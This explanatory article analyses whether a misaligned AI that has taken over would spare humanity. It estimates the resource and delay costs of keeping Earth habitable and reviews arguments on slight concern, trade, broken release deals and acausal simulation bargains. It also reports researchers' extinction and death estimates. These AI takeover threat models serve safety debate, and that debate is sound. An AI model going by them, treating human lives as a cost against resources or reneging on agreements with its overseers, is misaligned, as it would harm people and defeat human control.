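Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of power. With efficient technology, providing everyone with a decent life would take about 4 terawatts, a fifth of the power an AI would take over. That share would fall as the AI built more generating capacity. Binder (2026), in *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, considers a solar power system that covers all of Earth's land and generates about 6,000 terawatts, 300 times what humanity uses. Four terawatts would be less than 0.1 percent of that.

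People's share of the land does not shrink in this way. Feeding everyone a vegetarian diet would take 7 percent of Earth's land, and solar panels on that land could generate 420 terawatts.

Protecting the climate would reduce the AI's electricity supply more than sparing farmland would. Black panels of 20 percent efficiency add about 1.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, so generating the 6,000 terawatts that the land could supply would add 9,000 terawatts of heat. That is slightly above the level at which most people would face long periods of lethal heat. Limiting the warming to about 1.6 K allows only 1,200 terawatts of extra heat, and therefore 800 terawatts of electricity from panels on land, 87 percent less than the full amount. Panels at sea could make up much of the loss, since the same heat allows about 3,500 terawatts there, but they would shade a quarter of the ocean.

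For a patient AI, these losses mainly mean delay, and how long a delay depends on how fast its industry grows. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that robots able to do all physical work would at first take about a year to double in number. American factories already produce goods worth as much as their own equipment in about two years, and AI management and round-the-clock operation could shorten that. Later doublings might take only days or weeks, as they can in some animal populations, such as fruit flies (days) and rats (about six weeks).

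Binder estimates a similar speed from the energy needed to build solar power. The silicon panels in today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Most of a panel's mass keeps it working outdoors for decades, so Binder designed a flimsy system that lasts one year. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, it would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. After adding the factories and the delays in moving materials, Binder found that the energy system could double in ten days to a month. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains and might slow the growth of the rest of the economy.

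Suppose that sparing people leaves the AI's industry smaller by a fraction f when it starts to expand into space, and that industry there doubles every T years. The AI then lags behind where it would have been by

T × log₂(1 / (1 − f)).

| What the AI forgoes | Share of solar power from land | Delay if industry doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land for a vegetarian diet | 7% | 5 weeks | 1.5 days |
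| All present farmland | 32% | 7 months | 8 days |
| Power that would warm Earth by more than 1.6 K | 87% | 2.9 years | 6 weeks |

These delays could be too long, because an industry with a lower limit on its power use reaches that limit sooner and can start expanding into space earlier. They could also be too short, because an AI that did not care about the climate might build fusion reactors and boil the oceans to cool its machines. Each tenfold increase in the power it could have used on Earth adds 3.3 doublings, which take about three years at the slower growth rate and seven weeks at the faster one.

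How long an AI would depend on Earth is very uncertain. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) point out that people often predict huge collectors around the Sun within a few years of automated AI research, but hardly anyone has worked out how hard they would be to build. Denain and Ho know of only one public engineering study with explicit assumptions about AI labour, Binder's.

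### A gap in the Dyson swarm

Once the AI can build in space, it might surround the Sun with a Dyson swarm, many orbiting collectors that together catch much or all of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky estimates that the AI would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income by leaving a hole for Earth, the fraction of the Sun's output that Earth receives. That figure is right for the light that reaches Earth, but the hole has to let through much more.

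The reason is that the Sun's radius is 109 times Earth's, and light reaches Earth from every part of its disc. If the Sun were a point, a hole covering 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the swarm would be enough. With the real Sun, someone on Earth looking through a hole that size at Mercury's distance would see only a small spot of the Sun's surface, and Earth would get about one thirty-thousandth of its present light.

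The size of hole that Earth needs follows from geometry. The calculation here is an original one, and it treats the swarm as a thin spherical shell and Earth's orbit as a circle. Let S be the Sun's radius (6.96 × 10⁸ metres), R Earth's radius, d the distance between them and a the radius of the shell. Lines drawn from the edge of the Sun to the edge of Earth form a cone that narrows towards Earth, and the AI has to keep the whole cone clear. Where the cone passes through the shell, its radius is

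g = S(1 − a/d) + R(a/d).

At Mercury's average distance, a is 0.387 of d, and g comes to 4.29 × 10⁸ metres, or 429,000 kilometres. The hole's share of the shell is

πg² / 4πa² = (g / 2a)² = 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

That is 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure. As a share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, it is 2.3 million dollars instead of 77.

The hole also has to follow Earth around the Sun. The website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies calls such a gap possible but hard to arrange, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does. The AI could avoid the problem by leaving open a fixed ring all the way around the shell, in the plane of Earth's orbit. A band that extends a distance g on either side of that plane takes up

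4πag / 4πa² = g / a = 0.74 percent

of the shell, or more than 500 times as much as the moving hole.

Both openings get smaller as the shell gets closer to Earth, because the cone narrows:

| Distance of the shell from the Sun | Moving hole | Fixed ring |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury's orbit (0.39 of Earth's distance) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74% |
| Venus's orbit (0.72) | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.18% |
| 1.5 million km inside Earth's orbit (0.99) | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.009% |
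| Any distance, if the Sun were a point | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.004% |

Only one part in 30,000 of the light that passes through the hole hits Earth, so the AI could collect much of the rest. A second layer of collectors at Venus's distance, with its own smaller hole, would catch 94 percent of what came through the first. A third layer just inside Earth's orbit would reduce the loss to 2 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output, and collectors beyond Earth could catch most of that. With enough layers, the loss approaches Yudkowsky's figure. The AI would have to decide whether the recovered light justified building the extra collectors.

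A fixed ring is hard to keep open because every free orbit around the Sun lies in a plane through the Sun's centre, so every collector outside Earth's orbital plane crosses that plane twice per orbit. Very light reflectors can avoid this, because the pressure of sunlight can hold their orbital planes to one side of the Sun. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) describes families of these displaced orbits in parallel planes as a way to reduce collisions in a swarm. The same arrangement could leave an empty band between two of the planes.

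Ordinary collectors could instead turn edge-on whenever they passed between Earth and the Sun. One that orbited in Earth's plane at Mercury's distance would do so every 116 days, for at most seven hours. Averaged over the swarm, the share of light lost is the same 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, and no collector has to change its orbit. But the AI would have to keep the collectors working for as long as people lived on Earth. If 4 percent of the collectors in a complete shell jammed while facing the Sun, Earth would lose about 4 percent of its light, enough for ice to reach the tropics in one climate model.

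A real swarm would probably lose far more light through gaps between its satellites than through a moving hole for Earth. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), small satellites in random orbits regularly shadow one another. If their total area is τ times the area of the sphere they orbit on, they catch a fraction 1 − e^(−τ) of the light. With τ = 1, they catch 63 percent, and the 37 percent that escapes is about 27,000 times what the AI would lose through the hole. Without a hole, even this thin swarm would be deadly, since Earth would get only 37 percent of its present sunlight.

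### Heat from the collectors

The AI would have to manage heat as well as sunlight. Collectors heat up as they work, and unless they send the energy elsewhere, they radiate nearly all of it as infrared. According to the book's website, this infrared would cook Earth "if it weren't carefully aimed".

A rough calculation supports the warning. If a swarm inside Earth's orbit turned all the Sun's light into infrared and radiated it evenly in every direction, Earth would receive as much power in infrared as it now receives in sunlight, an average of 340 watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases and clouds would absorb most of it. With normal sunlight also arriving through the hole, Earth would absorb up to 578 watts per square metre instead of 238. Temperature rises with the fourth root of absorbed power, so the planet would warm by 60 to 70 K before any feedbacks. To keep the extra heat below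 1 percent of what Earth now absorbs, the AI would have to direct more than 99 percent of the infrared away from Earth. It might do this by making the collectors shiny on the side that faces Earth and pointing their radiators elsewhere, which would take more material but little of the Sun's energy.

Collectors beyond Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, so they would need no hole to let it through, but they would still radiate heat inwards. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculated the effect for a sphere made of solar cells. A complete sphere outside Earth's orbit would warm Earth by 140 K, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Spheres inside the orbit would either run too hot to work well or block too much of Earth's light.

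Peters's compromise is a partial sphere of solar collectors at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would turn 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 K. According to pv magazine, the collectors would cover 22 percent of the sphere and need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. An AI that limited its collectors this way to keep Earth cool would leave 78 percent of the Sun's light uncollected.

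To keep Earth lit and cool, the AI would therefore have to give up anywhere from most of the Sun's output to less than a billionth of it, depending on how much engineering it does. A superintelligence could presumably find a design close to the minimum, but it would have to plan for Earth from the start.

### What a delay costs

The Sun's entire output is about one part in 10²⁰ of the starlight in the affectable universe, a negligible fraction for an AI that can reach other galaxies. By sparing people, such an AI would lose mostly time, which matters because some galaxies pass out of reach while it waits.

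Ord calculates how fast this happens. The affectable universe is now a sphere with a radius r of 16.5 billion light years. Light that leaves Earth a year later has a year less in which to travel, so the radius shrinks by about one light year per year, measured in today's distances. The volume of a sphere is proportional to r³, so a small change Δr in the radius changes the volume by a fraction

3 × Δr / r = 3 × 1 / (16.5 billion) = 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

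Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion a year, so a month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion, or 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

An AI that waited a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of the galaxies now within reach, and waiting 100 million years would raise the loss to about 2 percent. The loss becomes large only with delays of a billion years or more, reaching about 20 percent after one billion years and 80 percent after ten billion. These percentages are nearly the same for spacecraft at any speed between 2 and 100 percent of the speed of light, because the smaller sphere that slower craft can reach shrinks in the same proportion.

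A spacecraft's speed matters far more than its departure date. Craft limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as those travelling at nearly light speed. Ord notes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the craft faster by even one part in 5 billion, or improved the chance of a successful launch by that much. If an AI would have delayed its launch anyway to improve its spacecraft, it might lose nothing by spending a month of that time on people.

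Some AIs would have no use for most of these galaxies. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, considers an AI that cares only about its home region and uses distant resources to compute for that region or defend it. Colonies that can never send anything home are worthless to such an AI. If it expands at close to the speed of light, they make up seven-eighths of the volume it could settle. The useful eighth shrinks at the same proportional rate as the whole, so a month's delay still reduces it by a fraction of 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

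All of this assumes that the expansion of space keeps accelerating, as in the standard cosmological model, and that travel between galaxies is possible. If the AI could never leave the Solar System, its total would be the Sun's remaining output. The Sun will shine for about another 5 billion years, so a month is again one part in 60 billion. The AI would then lose more by leaving Earth its sunlight than by the delay, because it would forgo at least 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output for as long as it kept Earth lit.

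### Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, AI safety researcher Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He expects most of the loss from sparing them to come from the delay in keeping Earth livable while industry grows, which he puts at "more like a month than a year". He thinks the delay would be only hours or days if AI advanced extremely fast, as Yudkowsky and Soares's institute expects.

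Ryan Greenblatt gives similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), but separates three ways of sparing people. Preserving Earth's environment would use the most resources, though Greenblatt expects it to take less than a billionth of what the AI eventually has. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry wrecks the planet would use less, and would delay the AI by probably under a month and very likely under a year. Scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs, or uploads, would use the least, perhaps a trillionth. Greenblatt counts uploading as death for anyone who would still object to it after careful thought.

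Neither researcher shows a calculation, but Ord's rate makes it possible to translate their fractions into delays:

| Share of the affectable universe | Equivalent delay | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 5 years | Christiano's highest figure; Greenblatt's upper limit for preserving Earth |
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 year | A delay Greenblatt considers very unlikely for keeping people alive |
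| 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 month | Christiano's rough guess for keeping Earth livable |
| 10⁻¹² | 2 days | Christiano's lowest figure; Greenblatt's figure for uploads |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 2 milliseconds | Leaving people the whole output of the Sun |

The upper limit for preserving Earth is consistent with the delays above. Forgoing 87 percent of the solar power from land delays the AI by 2.9 years at the slower growth rate, which loses it about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the affectable universe. An AI that could otherwise have used ten times as much power on Earth would be delayed by about six years and lose slightly more than a billionth of the affectable universe. At the faster growth rate, the same reduction in power would delay it by about three months.

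Building shelters could also plausibly delay the AI by a month. A decent life requires about 43 tonnes of buildings, roads and goods per person, or 360 billion tonnes for everyone. Building that much would take 12 years at the present rate of 30 billion tonnes a year. An industry 150 times as large could do it in a month, and its waste heat would warm Earth by only about 4 K if its energy use had grown in proportion. The AI could therefore let its industry grow to about that size, build the shelters, and move people into them before the climate became lethal. Sealed shelters with their own crops might take more material than ordinary buildings, though the Stanford torus would need only slightly more per person, apart from its shielding.

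The shelters would need little power compared with the output of a Dyson swarm. Growing everyone's food under lamps that turn half of their electricity into usable light would take about 140 terawatts, or one part in 2.7 trillion of the Sun's output. Keeping Earth lit would take more than a thousand times as much.

A billionth of the affectable universe is about 20 galaxies, and even a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that an AI might compare saving Earth with everything it could do with a whole galaxy, and choose the galaxy. Another estimated that the matter supporting one person for one second could instead perform as much computation as all present computers would in 3 billion years. Greenblatt agreed that the absolute loss is very large. The estimate of a billionth measures a share of the AI's resources, so it shows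 that sparing people is a small sacrifice only for an AI that would give up a fixed small fraction of what it had, however much that was.

### Impatience and racing

An AI would lose far more from a delay if it were impatient. Suppose it discounts future resources at a rate of ρ per year. A short delay of t years would then reduce the value of everything it will get by a fraction of about ρ × t. At 1 percent a year, a one-month delay would reduce that value by one part in 1,200, which is 50 million times the loss to a patient AI. The 2.9-year delay from limiting Earth's warming would reduce it by almost 3 percent.

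Greenblatt's estimate no longer holds if a month's delay reduces the value of the AI's future resources by much more than one part in a million. A discount rate of 0.0012 percent a year already reduces it by one part in a million a month. An AI with a rate of 1 percent would also care little about other galaxies, since resources a thousand years away would be worth less than a ten-thousandth of their present value. Earth and the nearby planets would make up much more of what it valued. However, Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs gain less from a takeover that takes years and are more likely to accept a deal with humans.

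Christiano mentions another exception, an AI that wants Earth in particular, for instance to turn it into a giant data centre. For such an AI, no amount of matter elsewhere would make up for leaving the planet alone.

Even a patient AI can lose a lot from a short delay if it has a rival. Two AIs might have industries of equal size and eventually divide all resources in proportion to the size of their industries. If one pauses for 30 days to protect people while the other keeps growing, the loss depends on the growth rate. If industry doubles every year, the share of the AI that paused falls from 50 percent to 48.6 percent. If industry doubles every two weeks, the rival grows more than fourfold during the pause, and the share falls to 18 percent. The AI that paused could lose everything if the rival then attacked it. At either growth rate, the two AIs together lose only 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the affectable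 universe, because the rival gains the share that the other gives up.

If two competing AIs paused for the same time, neither would fall behind the other. Greenblatt therefore treats a race as an exception only when the AIs cannot coordinate and the loss to any one of them is large. An agreement to pause may be hard to maintain, since an AI that resumed even a few days early would gain an advantage. In an interview for Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder discusses why competition makes it hard for anyone to keep growth low.

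A race between AIs would put people who live in the open at greater risk than people in shelters. Keeping the climate livable requires restraint from every AI with a large industry, because the heat from any one of them warms the whole planet. Shelters need only one willing AI, provided that the others leave them alone, but a weak AI would struggle to power them. Solar panels on land could supply 6,000 terawatts. An AI with 1 percent of that would have 60 terawatts, less than half of what it would need to light everyone's crops.

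## Whether slight concern or trade would be enough

Needing only a small share of Earth's resources protects people if the AI has some reason to leave them that share, but not otherwise. It might care slightly about people, or someone who wants them alive might offer it something in exchange. Either way, people survive if that reason matters more to the AI than what it could do with their share.

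### The break-even condition

Let R be all the resources an AI could ever have, c the fraction it loses by sparing people, V(R) the value it gets from its resources, and H the value it puts on people's survival. It spares them if

H > V(R) − V(R − cR).

Let R and V(R) equal 1, and let c equal 10⁻⁹, the upper limit of Greenblatt's estimate for preserving Earth. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, the right-hand side equals c, so the AI spares people if their survival is worth more to it than a billionth of everything else it could have.

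Diminishing returns lower the threshold, by an amount that depends on how fast they set in. If V is the square root of R, the last billionth of the resources is worth half as much, and the threshold falls only to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. It falls much further for an AI that a small part of the universe would nearly satisfy. An example is

V(R) = (1 + k)R / (R + k),

which reaches about half its maximum when R equals k. For small k, the threshold is about k × c. If a millionth of the affectable universe (some 20,000 galaxies) half satisfies the AI, people's survival has to be worth only 10⁻¹⁵ to it.

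A billionth of the starlight in the affectable universe equals the output of 100 billion Suns, or about 12 for each person alive. To give that up for humanity, an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would have to value each life as highly as what it could do with 12 Suns. For a one-month delay, the figure is about a quarter of a Sun per person.

An AI that places some value on human lives might still accept only a short delay to save them. A reader of Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for every person it kills and gains 1,000 units from every star it uses. Killing 8 billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing 8 million stars, so the reader expected it to slow its industry to avoid killing them. But 8 million stars like the Sun supply only about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the starlight in the affectable universe. Given how fast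 galaxies pass out of reach, the AI would accept a delay of about four hours.

### The case for expecting some concern

Christiano's comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* compares the share of resources needed for human survival to human spending. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year. Human societies would spend far more than that on many things they barely care about, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Even a billionth would be only 100,000 dollars a year.

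Christiano concludes that the dispute should be about whether an AI would care at all, because even a tiny preference would outweigh the tiny gain from taking people's share. He thinks that preferences form untidily, and that an AI has many ways to end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it. Suppose it has a hundred independent preferences, each with a 2 percent chance of favouring people's survival. The chance that at least one does is 87 percent. (The numbers are invented, and independence is as doubtful here as it was for satiable preferences.)

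He developed the argument in a discussion of Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Humans are the only minds of their kind observed so far, and they care slightly about weaker creatures. In Soares's paraphrase, this one case might justify starting at about a 50 percent chance that other minds would care too, and the differences between humans and AIs might lower that to 10 percent, but not to 0.1 percent.

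Yudkowsky explains human kindness as the product of about ten accidents. For example, early humans needed to trade favours, and they weren't clever enough to track favours and kinship exactly. Christiano summarises this view as giving aliens perhaps a 5 percent chance of being kind and AIs almost none. He replies that a trait with ten separate causes looks less like a fluke than a trait with one. Kindness in AIs also has its own causes, since AIs learn by imitating people and developers reward them for being kind.

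Christiano does find one difference between humans and AI persuasive. Evolution shaped human kindness before humans were clever enough to reason their way around it, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. Continued training could remove the AI's kindness, but only if being kind made it do worse in training.

Today's language models are ambiguous evidence of whether an AI would care about people. One reader said that they seem to care more than a little. Soares answered that predicting what a caring person would say hardly shows that the model itself cares. The reader replied that developers also train models to prefer some kinds of answer to others, which goes beyond prediction. Neither argument shows how a model would behave once it no longer needed anyone's approval.

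Another reader of the post suggested that people might not need the AI to be fond of them, because it could learn from human culture to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such an AI wouldn't want to create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing ones alone, as it would intelligent octopuses.

### What a slightly concerned AI might want

Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI will care a little about something resembling humans, but he doubts that this would save the people now alive. The concern would have to survive while the AI became far more capable and reflected on its own values, and he thinks instilling even a tiny concern of that kind is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem".

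One of his reasons is that the AI may prefer an altered version of humanity. He compares this to people who decide to preserve the natural environment and then change it deeply, for instance to stop wild animals from suffering. He might pay five dollars to give all fish what they want, but not if the same money could help them develop into creatures that understand friendship. An AI might similarly set aside resources for humans and then use them for something it liked better.

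Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound harder than it is. When most people try to help a creature and find that it hates their method, they try another. They don't need a complete theory of its interests to avoid killing it. Soares still expected well-meant help to go wrong, because a powerful helper can ruin someone by granting their wishes. For instance, a teenager with a foolish philosophy might wish to be committed to it for life. During the exchange, however, Soares became somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would keep people alive but warp them.

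Other participants doubted that concern for existing beings would last. One hated factory farming and would spend much of their own money to end it, but would not mind a future without chickens. Another expected that an AI that thought long enough would see no reason to favour existing minds over better ones it could create. A third replied that an AI with any kindness would foresee this and steer its own development to avoid it. That protection is incomplete, because the AI's values could change in a way that would horrify people without any step seeming wrong to the AI.

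If training can leave an AI with a trillionth part of kindness, it might also leave a trillionth part of cruelty, or of pleasure in having power over others. Christiano accepts that an AI may want things for people that they would hate. He was arguing only against the prediction that it would have no preference about them. If each of the hundred invented preferences also has a 2 percent chance of favouring some harmful treatment of people, the chance that at least one does is again 87 percent. Untidy preferences make it likely that an AI will take some interest in people, but they are weaker evidence that the interest will be benign.

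### Slight concern and a slight share

An agent that cares slightly about something may still spend none of its resources on it. The reader of Greenblatt's post who thought an AI might choose a galaxy over Earth gave the example of buying fruit. If peaches and apples cost the same, someone who values a peach at 5 dollars and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. An AI could likewise prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, and still spend nothing on keeping them alive.

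Greenblatt answered that by slight concern he meant being willing to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He thinks people often care in this way, and argues that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy. He accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no such restraint.

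Two utility functions show what separates the positions. Let S be the resources the AI spends on people. In the reader's version, the AI adds a fixed bonus H if people survive:

U = (R − S) + H.

The cost of a delay is a fraction of R, so it grows with the size of the universe while H stays the same. The more there is to gain, the less likely this AI is to spare anyone. In a version that fits Greenblatt's meaning, the two parts multiply:

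U = (R − S)^(1 − w) × S^w.

This is largest when S = wR. The AI devotes the fraction w of its resources to people however much it has, so a w of one billionth is enough if human survival requires one billionth of those resources.

A critic in the discussion saw the second pattern as a human failure to grasp large numbers that a superintelligence would not share. Greenblatt thinks it plausible, though not guaranteed, that a superintelligence would have such preferences. The disagreement is about the form of an AI's preferences, so a lower estimate of the resources humans need to survive would not settle it.

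Even the second pattern might not save people, because humanity could be one of many things the AI cares about slightly. If it gave a billionth of its resources to each of a billion causes, it would have nothing left, so it would have to leave some causes out. Greenblatt also considers it possible, though unlikely, that an AI would have a slight motive to save people but never act on it. Human organisations, for comparison, are bad at pursuing tiny goals unrelated to their main work.

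A long plan adds another risk because the AI could change its mind at any step. If it had a 99.9 percent chance of sparing people at each of 10,000 decisions, its chance of sparing them every time would be only about 1 in 22,000. A binding commitment made at the start would avoid this risk.

### Trade between people and the AI

Some people expect an AI to spare humanity because it can profit from trade. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky illustrates this principle with two imaginary countries that each need 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

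| Country | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns | Total without trade | Total with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both buns and hot dogs faster than Sylvania, but its advantage is greater for buns. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both countries end up with 30 of each and work fewer hours than they would without trade.

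The calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. It compares trade with no trade, but a much stronger party can also take the other's land. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, many of which went to glue factories after cars arrived because their work no longer paid for their hay. He also notes that Europeans who reached the Americas could gain more by taking the land than by trading with the people who lived on it.

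Solar power gives an idea of the wage people would need to earn. The 0.13 hectares that grow one person's vegetarian diet could instead hold panels producing about 50 kilowatts of electricity. If a machine could do that person's job on 100 watts, the AI would pay no more than 100 watts. That wage would cover about one five-hundredth of what the land was worth to the AI, so the person would starve even though trade would still benefit both sides in the economist's sense.

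Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange a human's atoms into a better trading partner. The horses that remain are alive largely because some people like them, which is concern rather than trade.

People have more to offer before a takeover, while they still control whether the AI runs freely. They might agree to release it in exchange for half the universe. Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, argues that they could not enforce the deal, because the AI would already have what it wanted by the time it had to keep its side.

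Some theories of rational choice would have an AI keep such a promise even so, but only if people would have refused to release an AI that was going to cheat. To do that, they would need to understand its mind well enough to tell an honest AI from one that imitates honesty. Soares thinks anyone who understood that much could probably build an AI that treated people well without a bargain.

### Payment by aliens or simulators

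An AI that spread through space might also eventually meet aliens who wanted humans alive and had something to offer in return. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would scan human brains before killing people, in case aliens later wanted to buy the scans. He doesn't regard this as survival, and the aliens might not be kind. Any such meeting would also be far in the future. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, argues that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, since a closer one would already have reached Earth.

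Under Matolcsi's own proposal, no one has to meet. Suppose a civilisation much like humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values, then settles a large part of the universe. It then runs many simulations of worlds that are about to build a superintelligence, convincing enough that a young AI inside one cannot tell that its world is artificial.

In some simulations, the AI takes over. If it then changes its own code so that it will never harm the humans and will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms the humans, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before making the change, they give it at most a computer to run on.

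An AI that takes over the real Earth would face the same choice without knowing which situation it was in. Sparing people would lose it one planet if its world was real and gain it ten if its world was a simulation. If q is the probability of being in such a simulation, sparing them pays when

10q > 1 − q, or q > 1/11.

Philosophers call this kind of arrangement acausal trade. Each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do, although neither can contact or affect the other. The successful civilisation gives up planets so that people survive in places where humanity failed.

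The price depends on how often civilisations succeed. Suppose a fraction p of them do, each running N simulations and paying P in each, and sparing people costs an AI a fraction C of its resources. There are pN simulated AIs for every 1 − p real ones, so an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount will cooperate if pNP > (1 − p)C. The civilisation's total payment, NP, must therefore be more than

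C × (1 − p) / p.

If C is a billionth and half of civilisations succeed, each successful one has to spend a billionth of its resources. If one in a thousand succeeds, it has to spend a millionth. If fewer than about one in a billion succeed, they would need more resources than they have. This assumes that all the civilisations have equal resources.

Soares suspects that success is far rarer than that. If it required 75 quantum events, each with even odds, to go humanity's way, its probability would be about 3 × 10⁻²³. The successful worlds would then have to give up nearly 400 times everything they had to secure even one star for the failed ones. Matolcsi replies that the relevant probability is the success rate of all civilisations roughly like this one, including those that diverged from it 200 years ago. That rate could be much higher than the chance of success from the present position.

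Soares also sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans. They might instead reward an AI for achieving its own goals, or for building giant gold obelisks. He thinks an AI could recognise the real world, partly because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation inside it. Matolcsi answers that a civilisation spanning galaxies could interfere with what a simulated AI observes and even with its reasoning. He also thinks the descendants of a civilisation like humanity are among the most likely simulators of this moment in history. He wrote the proposal partly to show a future AI that some people would make such an offer, and he has pledged to help fulfil it if he can.

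He lists several ways the plan could fail. An AI might not take the idea of simulators seriously. It might want things so terrible that no decent civilisation would reward it. The offer would also do little to prevent deaths during the takeover, because an AI in a hurry to defeat its rivals would have more at stake than a few planets.

These exotic payments have to cover only a small amount of resources. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, the researcher Carl Shulman disputes Soares's claim that killing people would be easier than preventing them from building a rival AI. He argues that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little power compared with the person's own body. Even if they used ten times as much power as the body, guarding everyone would take about one part in 46 trillion of the Sun's output. A critic replies that the guards would have to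 succeed for as long as people lived, and that someone might eventually find a way to build an AI in secret.

Shulman thinks weak motives become important because human survival would take so few resources. An AI might keep people alive for scientific study, or because it is unsure how other powerful beings would react if it killed humans.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt has used these considerations to estimate rough probabilities, all of which assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over. They are personal judgements from a post he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. In the version published by Redwood Research, he gives an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gives about a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AI is impatient, AIs are racing each other, or the AI fails to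 act on the motive. Together, these estimates imply about a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

He then estimates the deaths from three causes:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die, including extinction |
| An AI that wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including extinction |
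| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

He estimates about a 25 percent chance of extinction overall and an expected death toll of around half of all people. The death toll is an average over outcomes ranging from almost no deaths to everyone's. The risk in the last row matters because slight concern would do little to reduce it. An AI that would delay its industry by a month to save people might still kill billions of them if that made its victory more certain.

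In later comments, Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic. He raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something similarly bad to them, to perhaps 35 percent. He put the chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive at about 35 percent. He gave a 75 percent chance that trade would supply such a motive, provided that the AI takes trades of this kind seriously and nobody offers it more for something else. About 60 percent of his confidence that an AI would have some small motive to keep people alive came from trade, the part of the argument with the least evidence.

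The reader who imagined an AI weighing lives against stars accepted the outline of Greenblatt's argument but assigned much lower probabilities to the motives. The reader put the chance that training would produce the right preferences at 1 percent, the chance of acausal trade with successful humans at 1 percent, and the chance of trade with aliens at 5 to 10 percent, for a total of at most 10 to 15 percent, compared with Greenblatt's 85. The reader argued that developers who could make an AI truly care about people would probably have prevented the takeover, and that an AI with a distorted version of that concern would be more likely to fill computers with crude imitations of people praising its work.

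Replacing 85 percent with 15 percent in Greenblatt's calculation lowers the chance that small motives exist and are enough from about 70 percent to 12 percent. The forecast therefore depends mainly on a number nobody has measured.

### Survival under an AI's control

Greenblatt's estimates count people as survivors even if they have lost all influence over the future. They might live in shelters on a ruined planet, or as uploads if they agreed to it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that an AI with a secure hold on the future could protect humanity using few of its resources, and let it flourish within whatever share the AI had allotted. The AI would still need to care enough about people not to let them die out.

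Shulman notes that the AI could also avoid confining people to the Solar System or to primitive technology while giving up few resources. But it would need a reason to give them more than survival, and a motive just strong enough to make it provide shelters might not be enough to make it preserve a living planet.

Slight concern also might not extend to everyone. If an AI cared about each person, saving 8 billion people would be worth 8,000 times as much to it as saving a million. If it cared only that humanity survived, it could keep about 40,000 people, which Cameron Smith considered a safe population for a starship, in a well-supplied habitat and let everyone else die.
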